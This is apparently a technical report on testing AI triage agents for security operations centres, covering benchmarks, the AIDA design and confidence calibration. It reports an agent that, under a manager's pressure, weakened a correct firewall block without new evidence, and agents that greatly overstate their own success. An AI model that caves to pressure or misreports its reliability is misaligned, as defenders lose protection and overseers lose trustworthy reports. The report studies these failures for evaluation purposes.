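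The record also needs a way to mark a case as unresolved. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system that labels alerts "Undetermined" when there is insufficient evidence. It groups these with false alarms as non-actionable, so a SOC that reviews only actionable alerts would never see them. The system had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but the main results don't include a miss rate. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor.

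### Five methods on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues kept detailed records of this kind for ALERT-BENCH, their October 2026 test of agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. They replayed recorded activity through a working SIEM, where agents could find related alerts, search for an address or username, count alerts and look for unusual patterns. Each agent started with only the alert and had to decide what to look for, whereas an earlier benchmark, *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), gave the agent a selected recording of network traffic for each triage task.

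They compared five common methods of organising an agent's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each method investigated each alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations. The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct in the table are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Method | How it works | Attacks dismissed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in a single pass | 91 | 40.4% |
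| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 158 | 70.2% |

Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks. Most of the missed attacks could be recognised, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one method.

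### When a search finds nothing

ReAct dismissed 69 of 70 attacks (98.6%) when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 47 of 155 (30.3%) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt had a similar but smaller gap, at 80.0% and 27.6%.

An empty search is evidence only if the search could have found something, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count:

odds of an attack after the search = odds before × P(nothing found | attack) / P(nothing found | harmless)

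Suppose 18% of alerts are attacks, and a well-chosen search returns nothing for 10% of attacks and 80% of harmless alerts. After an empty result, the probability of an attack falls to about 2.7%. If the agent searches the wrong hour, the result will be empty whether or not the alert is an attack, so the probability stays at 18%.

The agents' searches in ALERT-BENCH were closer to the second case. Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after retrieving no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the alerts dismissed after an empty search were about as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random. On a network where attacks are rare, nearly all such dismissals would be correct, and the SOC might never notice that agents were dismissing alerts after finding nothing.

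In longer investigations, ReAct had more chances to run searches that returned nothing. It escalated 86.5% of attacks when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two searches returned nothing. Part of this gap may be because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise. But when both methods found records, ReAct judged them about as well as Direct-Prompt. Of 120 such attacks, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often ended up with no records.

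None of the five methods checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert. Four of them made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 for dismissals and 1.24 for escalations. A SOC needs the opposite pattern, because wrongly dismissing an alert does more harm than wrongly escalating one.

### Changing a verdict without new evidence

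In ALERT-BENCH, asking an agent to check its own work made its verdicts worse. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by creating false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's review corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 verdict changes, the agent retrieved no new record between the first verdict and the second, and only reinterpreted what it already had. A reviewer can find such cases in any investigation record that preserves the order of events, and they are worth reviewing again.

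Pressure from people can have the same effect. In one task in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent had correctly switched on a firewall rule after an attacker got malicious commands through to a company's orders database. The manager of the online shop then blamed the rule for failed checkouts and demanded an immediate fix. Hy3, one of the models tested, first asked for the shop's missing log. It later decided, without any new evidence, that the rule could log matching traffic instead of blocking it, which would let the attack through. Hy3 reached a decision based on the evidence in 77.19% of its runs on this task, but later damaged that decision in 15.15% of those runs. For Qwen-3.8-Max, the figures were 89.11% and 9.72%.

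### How AIDA separates the claim from the review

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct these faults. Three of its roles use a language model, and a fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software that runs the searches.

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches. The Executor runs them and adds each result to a ledger, labelled as successful, empty or failed. No role can overwrite an entry.
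2. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and states its confidence.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for specific information that is missing.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides the case or asks for another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

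The Judge requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to support an escalation. For a dismissal, it requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA dismissed seven attacks, a miss rate of 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, only about 12 of which were harmless. It ran an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert, compared with 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay roughly $1,090 daily.

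One investigation concerned a successful login to a mail server by a user called Rebecca Blake. The Strategist found seven logins to her account from one internal address within three minutes, decided that a script was responsible and proposed to escalate the alert with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting could produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and closed the alert with 0.90 confidence. The dataset's labels confirm that it was harmless. (How often agents are this confident when wrong is a separate question.)

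The record supports the Judge's criticism of the Strategist better than it supports the dismissal. Seven quick logins are weak evidence of an attack, and the Strategist cited little else. But nobody checked whether Blake's mail program had reconnected seven times. An intruder who had her password and controlled her computer could have left the same entries. The dismissal therefore depends on how thoroughly the agent searched the surrounding activity, and a reviewer would have to read the queries to judge that.

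AIDA's ledger doesn't preserve everything a reviewer might need either. The Executor shortens each result to the fields it selects as relevant, and the Strategist receives only summaries of older evidence. A SOC that adopts this design should also keep the original results, in case the verdict depends on a field the Executor dropped.

### What lowered the miss rate?

The debate between the roles probably wasn't the main reason AIDA missed fewer attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping a harmless alert from being escalated. It never reversed a proposal to dismiss a real attack, and it never requested a second round of searches.

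A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports this reading. The Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50 of the attacks. The full system had a higher F1, 0.952 compared with 0.917, but the difference could be due to chance, and the full system used more than five times as many tokens. The separate Judge did help prevent false alarms, which rose from one to nine when the researchers removed it and let the Adversary decide.

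The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. They include a warning that a lack of related events doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that for scans the alert's contents, such as the requested web address, may be the only sign of an attack. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recorded scenario. The paper includes these instructions but not those of the five other methods, so readers can't tell whether the other agents received a similar warning. The comparison would be fairer if Direct-Prompt, which costs a fraction as much to run, were given the same warning.

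The instructions also suit this particular test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from web scans that either guessed the names of hidden pages or probed WordPress sites for known flaws. Two detection rules about failed web requests account for 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing all the others would have scored an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's 0.958. That approach would work badly on a network where broken links set off the same alerts, but its success here makes the sample a weak test of investigative skill. AIDA missed four of the five attacks that weren't web scans, but five is too few to estimate a miss rate for other kinds of attack.

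AIDA did well on a second scenario from the same family of datasets, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts, though the paper doesn't report how the five other methods performed there. The one miss followed a poorly chosen search. The alert was part of a scan that requested many different web addresses, and the Strategist searched for the single address named in the alert. The search returned only that alert, and all three roles accepted this as sufficient. Searching for the computer that sent the requests would probably have revealed the rest of the scan.

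Even a well-chosen search can't resolve every case. Three of AIDA's seven misses in the main test had log lines identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and the process number. An analyst might need information from outside the logs, such as whether someone had approved maintenance that day.

The results also depend on the model. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may choose better searches or treat empty results more carefully. Nobody has yet published results for the five methods on ALERT-BENCH with a current model. AIDA reached an F1 of 0.952 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, but only 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. A buyer can't infer an agent's reliability from its design alone and should test it with the model the vendor will supply.

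### When a demonstration can replace an explanation

Agents that look for flaws in software can offer stronger evidence than a record of searches. If an agent claims that a program mishandles certain files, it can supply a file that makes the program crash. Anyone can run the program on that file and check the result without relying on the agent's reasoning. Security researchers call such an input a proof of vulnerability.

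DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, built its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) around this kind of evidence. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how the organisers awarded points:

| Submission | Points |
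|---|---|
| A proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A judgement on whether another tool's report of a flaw is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Early submissions earned more points than late ones. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the organisers then multiplied each team's total for a challenge by an accuracy factor. A team with 90% of its submissions correct lost almost nothing, one with 50% correct lost 6%, and one with 40% correct lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty of (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. The penalty is lenient, but without it the team Theori would have finished second. A SOC might want a harsher one, since every false report takes up an analyst's time.

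The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA gives the patching rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 is 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found. The systems also found unplanted flaws. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

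One part of the contest allows a rough comparison between demonstrations and a language model's judgement. The organisers sent out 13 reports of supposed flaws, of which eight were valid. Two teams that relied mainly on a model's judgement were right about 10 and 9 of the 13. Calling every report valid would have been right about eight. Three other teams mainly accepted a report only if it matched a flaw they had already demonstrated. Trail of Bits assessed one report and was right. Fuzzing Brain assessed seven, all correctly according to the paper's main text, although an appendix gives its accuracy as 87.5%. Team Atlanta assessed eight but wrongly accepted two invalid reports, because it matched them to crashes that the reports didn't describe. A crash proves that a program has a flaw, but a team must still show that the report describes that flaw.

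Thirteen reports are too few to rank the two approaches, but they show a limit of proofs. The three teams that relied on them could confirm valid reports but not reject invalid ones. A failed attempt to crash a program, like an empty search, counts against a flaw only if the attempt would probably have worked had the flaw been there. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried the input once threw away a valid proof. The organisers ran each test 100 times by default.

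### Why a passed test doesn't prove that a patch is correct

A demonstration can also test a patch. If the input no longer crashes the program, the patch has stopped at least that attack. But a patch can hide a crash without repairing its cause. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a program in code that catches every error, and calls a patch that passes this test only "likely correct". In the final, the organisers made the test harder by requiring each patch to withstand the crashing inputs found by every team, as Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains. A patch that blocked only one input was therefore less likely to score.

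Zhang, Park and colleagues measured how many bad patches get through automatic tests. They gave two patching agents the planted flaws together with working proofs, and kept the patches that passed every automatic check, meaning that the program built, the crash was gone and the existing tests still ran. Two experts then reviewed each patch and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent (46%). Some rejected patches stopped an endless loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions. Another prevented a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures. The simpler agent used a model from February 2025, and Claude Code a version from that August, so current agents may make fewer such mistakes, though the automatic checks would still miss any they don't test for.

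An engineer in a SOC can check some of a security agent's claims by demonstration. If the agent reports that a request could break into a web server, the engineer can send the same request to an isolated copy of the server. If it reports that an attachment is malicious, the engineer can open it on a test machine. Neither experiment can establish who sent the request or attachment, or why, and an authorised tester might have sent the same one. The engineer can't test a login like Rebecca Blake's this way, because the password worked as it should and the only question is who typed it.

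## How is an agent's confidence produced and scored?

In the Rebecca Blake case, one of AIDA's roles reported 95% confidence that the alert needed escalating, and another then closed it with 90% confidence. A language model generated both numbers. A fair test of such numbers needs many verdicts with known outcomes, because even verdicts with perfectly calibrated 90% confidence are wrong one time in ten. It also helps to know how the agent produces its confidence figure, since some methods use more information than others and some are unavailable to a buyer.

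### Asking the model

The method that needs the least extra computation, almost none, is to instruct the model to add a line such as "Confidence: 0.90" to its verdict. This works with any model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version in which the model lists several candidate answers and divides a total of 1 among them and "none of the above". For an alert about a large upload, it might assign 0.70 to a scheduled backup, 0.15 to data theft, 0.10 to personal files and 0.05 to none of these. An analyst who saw only "backup, 0.70" wouldn't know that the model ranked theft second.

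Other agents express confidence in words, such as "probably benign" or "high". An engineer can turn these labels into numbers by counting how often verdicts with each label were correct.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, in the same way as the rest of its reply. Wang and Zhang warn that this confidence may reflect a learned style of communication rather than what the model knows, and that it can change with the wording of the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also tend to give high, round numbers.

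An engineer can check whether a model's confidence is consistent by asking about each verdict separately. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "harmless" and, in a fresh conversation, 0.60 to "attack". These can't both be right, because they add up to 1.5. A method called DiNCo corrects for this. In the simplest case, it divides the stated confidence by the total, which reduces 0.90 to 0.60, and then averages the result with a measure of agreement between repeated answers.

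### Reading the model's token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single word, an engineer can read the probabilities of "harmless" and "attack" at the point where the model writes it. In another version, called P(True), the engineer shows the model its own verdict, asks whether it is true and reads the probability of the answer "True".

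*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to the confidence figure itself. When the model has written "0." and is about to write the next digit, the method takes the probability P(d) of each of the ten digits:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), for d = 0 to 9

Suppose the model gives 60% to the digit 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5. It would most likely write a figure above 0.9, but the formula gives 0.88 because it also counts the probabilities of 8 and 5. But the formula can't produce a figure above 0.95, so a SOC that needs to tell 95% from 99.9% would have to read further digits.

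A token's probability can also be high just because the token fits what the agent has already written. After the agent has written three paragraphs arguing that an upload was a backup, "harmless" may be almost certain to come next, whether or not the argument is sound.

Access to token probabilities is often the larger obstacle. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting replies in a fixed data format. Such a format is convenient for passing an agent's verdicts to other software. OpenAI's *model guidance* lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that don't support switching reasoning off, so its token probabilities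 are unavailable if the earlier restriction still applies. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the logprobs field as always empty. A vendor that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

### Repeating the investigation

An engineer can also run the agent on the same alert several times and use the share of runs that reach the most common verdict as the confidence. If eight of ten runs dismiss the alert, the confidence is 0.80. This method, called self-consistency, needs only the agent's output. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites evidence that consistency measures can work better than token probabilities.

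When the answers are free text, software first has to group them by meaning, because "scheduled backup" and "nightly backup job" are the same finding. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread:

entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of runs in group C. The entropy is zero if all ten runs agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 0.69 if they split five to five.

It's better to compare verdicts than searches. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries can return the same result, and that identical requests can return different results after the environment has changed. Every run should therefore use the same saved copy of the logs, so that the data doesn't change between runs.

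Running AIDA ten times per alert instead of once would raise its daily bill for 10,000 alerts from roughly $1,090 to $10,900. Three runs are cheaper, but with two possible verdicts they can only produce a confidence of 67% or 100%.

Agreement between runs also shows only that a verdict is stable. In ALERT-BENCH, Self-Consistency still dismissed 54% of the attacks. Runs can agree because they all searched the wrong hour and found nothing. Engineers can reword the instructions or the alert between runs to expose verdicts that depend on small details.

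### Combining models

An ensemble asks several models about the same alert and compares their answers. If two models both put the probability of an attack at 50%, each finds the evidence ambiguous. If one says 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree almost completely. A standard formula that Lin and colleagues set out separates these cases:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement between models

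Total uncertainty is one bit in both examples. Disagreement between the models accounts for none of it in the first and 0.92 bits in the second. An agent facing ambiguous evidence could search for more or ask the computer's owner. Strong disagreement suggests that at least one model lacks relevant knowledge. But models with similar training can make the same mistake, and comparing them may not reveal that a log source has stopped working.

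Some methods combine different signals from one model. BSDetector gives 70% of the weight to agreement between runs and 30% to the model's answer when asked whether its verdict is correct. Wang and Zhang used question-answering tasks to compare 24 methods that need only a model's output. No method was best in every condition, but combined methods did well in most.

### What a buyer can obtain

Many published methods require access that customers of a closed model don't have. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, 16 of which needed token probabilities or other internal data.

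| Source of confidence | What it requires | Can a buyer obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The agent's written output | Yes, if the product displays it |
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token | Only if the model's developer and the vendor both provide them |
| Repeated runs | A way to rerun an alert on the same logs | Yes, on a test system, at several times the cost |
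| Ensemble | Several models | Partly, by running a second product on the same alerts |

### Scoring 1,000 verdicts

Whatever the source of a confidence figure, the formal condition for calibration is the same:

P(verdict is right | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p that the agent uses

Suppose a buyer tests an agent on 1,000 alerts with known outcomes. The numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Errors promised | Errors found |
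|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 570 | 95% | 6 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 30 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 | 40 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share right − average confidence|

ECE = 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.054

When confidence is close to 100%, a gap of a few percentage points can mean several times as many errors as the stated confidence implies. The average gap is only 5.4 points, but the top group has 30 errors where the agent's stated confidence implied six. The middle group has the wider gap, at ten points, but only twice the implied number of errors. Errors in the top group matter more because a SOC is most likely to act on those verdicts without review.

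The result can also depend on how the tester forms the groups. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal ranges, which would put 0.90 and 0.99 together. Combining them here would not change the ECE, because the agent is overconfident in both groups. But if the agent had been right in 294 of the 300 verdicts at 0.90, the ECE would be 0.048 with separate groups and zero with a combined group, where average confidence and the share right would both be exactly 96%. A buyer should therefore ask for the full table as well as the ECE. ECE also tends to come out too high in small tests, because even a perfectly calibrated agent will show some gap by chance when groups are small.

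The Brier score avoids groups. It compares each confidence figure cᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. A wrong verdict adds 0.98 to the sum if the agent stated a confidence of 0.99, but only 0.36 if it stated 0.60. The sum for all 1,000 verdicts is 104.46, so the score is about 0.104. The 30 errors in the top group contribute more than a quarter of the sum.

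An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If a verdict has a true probability q of being right and the agent states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

A vendor could still improve the Brier score by leaving out hard cases. If the agent abstained on the 100 verdicts at 0.60 and the vendor dropped them from the test, the score would fall from 0.104 to 0.089 even though no verdict had improved. In their test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse most often on difficult questions. A security agent may be right to pass hard cases to a person, so a vendor should report the number passed on alongside the score.

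Both measures also score false alarms and missed attacks the same way. The 30 errors at 0.99 could be either, so a buyer needs separate tables for dismissals and escalations.

### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

The agent was right in 870 of the 1,000 cases. If it had written "0.87" beside every verdict, its ECE would have been zero, but an analyst couldn't have told from the scores which verdicts to recheck. An agent that always states 99% has the same fault.

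The Brier score does penalise the constant forecast, giving it 0.113, which is worse than the agent's 0.104, because it also rewards confidence that separates easy cases from hard ones. The difference is small, and a Brier score means little without such a comparison. If 1% of alerts were attacks, an agent that dismissed every alert with 99% confidence would get a seemingly excellent score of 0.0099 while missing every attack.

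AUROC measures discrimination directly, as the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The test's 870 right verdicts and 130 wrong ones make 113,100 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 66,600 pairs, and 33,900 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.74. The constant forecast scores 0.50, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it would still be 0.74 if the agent had stated 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

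A risk-coverage curve shows what a SOC gains by letting the agent decide only the cases where it is most confident. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 13% |

If the SOC can accept errors in 5% of automatic decisions, its analysts must handle 400 of the 1,000 alerts. With a constant forecast, the SOC could only choose cases at random, and the risk would stay at about 13% at any coverage.

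### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns confidence figures into a set of possible answers that comes with a guarantee. In triage, the set might contain "harmless", "attack" or both, and an alert goes to a person if it contains both. Lin and colleagues describe the most common version, split conformal prediction:

1. The engineer collects n alerts with known outcomes that played no part in training the agent.
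2. For each alert, the engineer calculates 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the true answer. A high result means that the truth surprised the agent.
3. The engineer chooses a permitted error rate α, sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.
4. For a new alert, the set includes every answer for which 1 minus the agent's probability is no higher than the limit.

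The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the agent is badly calibrated, although a poor agent will produce more sets that contain both answers.

The 1,000 verdicts can serve as the labelled alerts, assuming that an agent 90% confident in one answer assigns 10% to the other. With α at 5%, the limit is the 951st result, which is 0.90, so the set includes every answer to which the agent assigns at least 10%. The set contains one answer for verdicts at 0.99 and both answers for those at 0.90 and 0.60, so 400 alerts go to a person.

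The set contains the correct answer for 97% of these 1,000 alerts, but that figure includes the 400 sets that contain both answers and so can't be wrong. The agent decides the other 600 alerts alone and gets 5% of them wrong. If the engineer permits an error rate of only 2%, the limit rises to 0.99 and every alert goes to a person.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all alerts. If 1% of alerts were attacks, sets that always contained only "harmless" would meet a 95% guarantee but miss every attack. An engineer can instead apply the procedure to attacks alone, which requires at least 19 labelled attacks for a 95% guarantee and many more for a stable limit.

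All of this assumes that the labelled alerts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. An attacker who adopts a new method after the engineer collects the alerts breaks this assumption, and a change in the base rate can break it too. Lin and colleagues add that the steps of one investigation aren't exchangeable either, because each search depends on earlier results. It is safer to apply the method to whole investigations than to individual searches.

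A buyer can use conformal prediction without access to the model, since it needs only the agent's confidence figures and enough labelled alerts.

### When to escalate

A SOC still has to decide how much confidence is enough to close an alert. The cost rule for isolating a laptop applies here too, with escalation in place of isolation. If p is the probability of an attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), escalation is cheaper when

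p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the SOC should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 (about 9.1%) chance of being an attack. An agent that dismisses an alert with 90% confidence is reporting a 10% chance of an attack, so the SOC should escalate that alert. A rule that closes every alert the agent dismisses with more than 90% confidence can also be too lax, even at this modest ratio.

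Overconfidence can put an alert on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the 600 verdicts at 0.99 were all dismissals and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then about 2%. The agent's stated chance of an attack is 1%, so the alerts would be closed, but the true rate is 5%. Closing them would do as much harm as 1,500 false alarms, because 30 are attacks, whereas escalating them would produce 570 false alarms. The formula assumes that the analyst always reaches the right answer, so escalation helps less in a SOC where analysts are tired or rushed.

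Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the 0.091 threshold on the UNSW-NB15 dataset with simulated analysts. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, a random forest missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. With recalibrated scores and the lower threshold, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. They changed the scores and the threshold at the same time, so we can't tell from this result how much recalibration helped. They also didn't compare the rule with escalating every alert, which would miss nothing. They credit an additional rule that escalates uncertain alerts (scores between 0.45 and 0.55), but it can't have changed any decision because those scores are already above 0.091.

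### Recalibration

A buyer can correct overconfidence without changing the agent by learning from labelled cases what each stated figure is worth. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the agent's score, and the engineer chooses a and b to fit the known outcomes. If the agent states a probability c, a suitable score is its log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.13, the curve changes 0.99 to 0.95, 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.60 to 0.59, which are close to the shares that were right.

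Isotonic regression finds the corrected values that best fit the outcomes while ensuring that higher stated confidence never leads to a lower corrected figure. In the example, it replaces the three figures with 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. If the 0.90 group had been right 97% of the time, more often than the 0.99 group, the method would have merged the two and given both about 0.957. Because it doesn't assume a particular curve, it is more likely than Platt scaling to fit chance patterns when there are few labelled cases. Platt scaling needs fewer cases but fits badly if the errors don't follow its curve. Chowdhury and Tanvir used Platt scaling for a logistic regression model and isotonic regression for the random forest.

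| Confidence for the same 1,000 verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent stated it | 0.054 | 0.1045 | 0.74 |
| Always 0.87 | 0 | 0.1131 | 0.50 |
| After isotonic regression | 0 | 0.1005 | 0.74 |

Recalibration doesn't change AUROC here because the verdicts stay in the same order. The top group still contains 30 errors. The SOC can use the corrected figure to anticipate them, but an analyst still can't tell which of the 600 verdicts are wrong.

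The perfect ECE in the last row is also misleading, because the method was scored on the same verdicts used to fit its corrections. A fair test needs a second set of labelled alerts. Both sets should resemble the alerts the agent will handle, and the buyer should refit the corrections whenever the vendor changes the model.

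## Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

An agent's stated confidence helps a SOC find errors only if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong. Researchers have tested this on quiz questions, programming, online shopping, simulated housework and data analysis. None of the studies in this section used security alerts.

An agent that fails more often can overstate its average accuracy by more. A coding agent that fails most of its tasks can overstate it by more than 50 percentage points, while a triage agent that is right 99% of the time can overstate it by at most one point. These studies are therefore better evidence of how stated confidence goes wrong than of how large the error will be in a SOC.

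### Single questions

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant et al., July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions involved picturing how objects move, a quarter involved precise arithmetic, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest asked for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each time, the model chose one of four answers and stated the probability that its choice was right.

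Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence figures were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

A perfectly calibrated model can still score worse than the guesser's 0.1875. For example, a model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25. That is the worst score a perfectly calibrated model can expect, so Flash-Lite, which scored above it, was clearly miscalibrated. A model that scored between 0.1875 and 0.25 might only have found the questions hard.

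A fairer baseline for each model is a constant forecast of its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower (better), at 0.103, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person is too small a sample to compare models with people. The best models were slightly underconfident on the supposedly unknowable questions. They stated about 25% confidence but were right more often, perhaps because some answers were easier to guess than the researchers intended.

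All three developers in the test have since released newer models, so these rankings are dated. Newer models aren't necessarily better calibrated. Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the test, did worse than the company's previous generation. Settings also affect calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting.

### Agents that review finished work

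An agent's result depends on a whole series of actions, which makes it harder to predict than the answer to one question. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that affect about four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the first would succeed or had succeeded. It made this estimate under four conditions:

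- before the work, with the task description and permission to read the code but not run it;
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps;
- after the work, with the finished patch;
- after the work, with instructions to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

The table compares the results before and after the work. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

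| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success. Across all conditions, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. The second agent judged a patch written by another copy of the same model. Vendors use the same arrangement when they have one language model check another's verdict.

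Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better in all three models, even though the agent making them had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. But the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Asking early also didn't eliminate overconfidence, since Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the work averaged 99%.

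As agents worked, their confidence usually fell whether or not they were going to succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below the true success rate. The averages for successful and failed tasks stayed within five percentage points of each other. If security agents behave similarly, a SOC that calls in an analyst whenever confidence drops would be about as likely to interrupt a sound investigation as a failing one.

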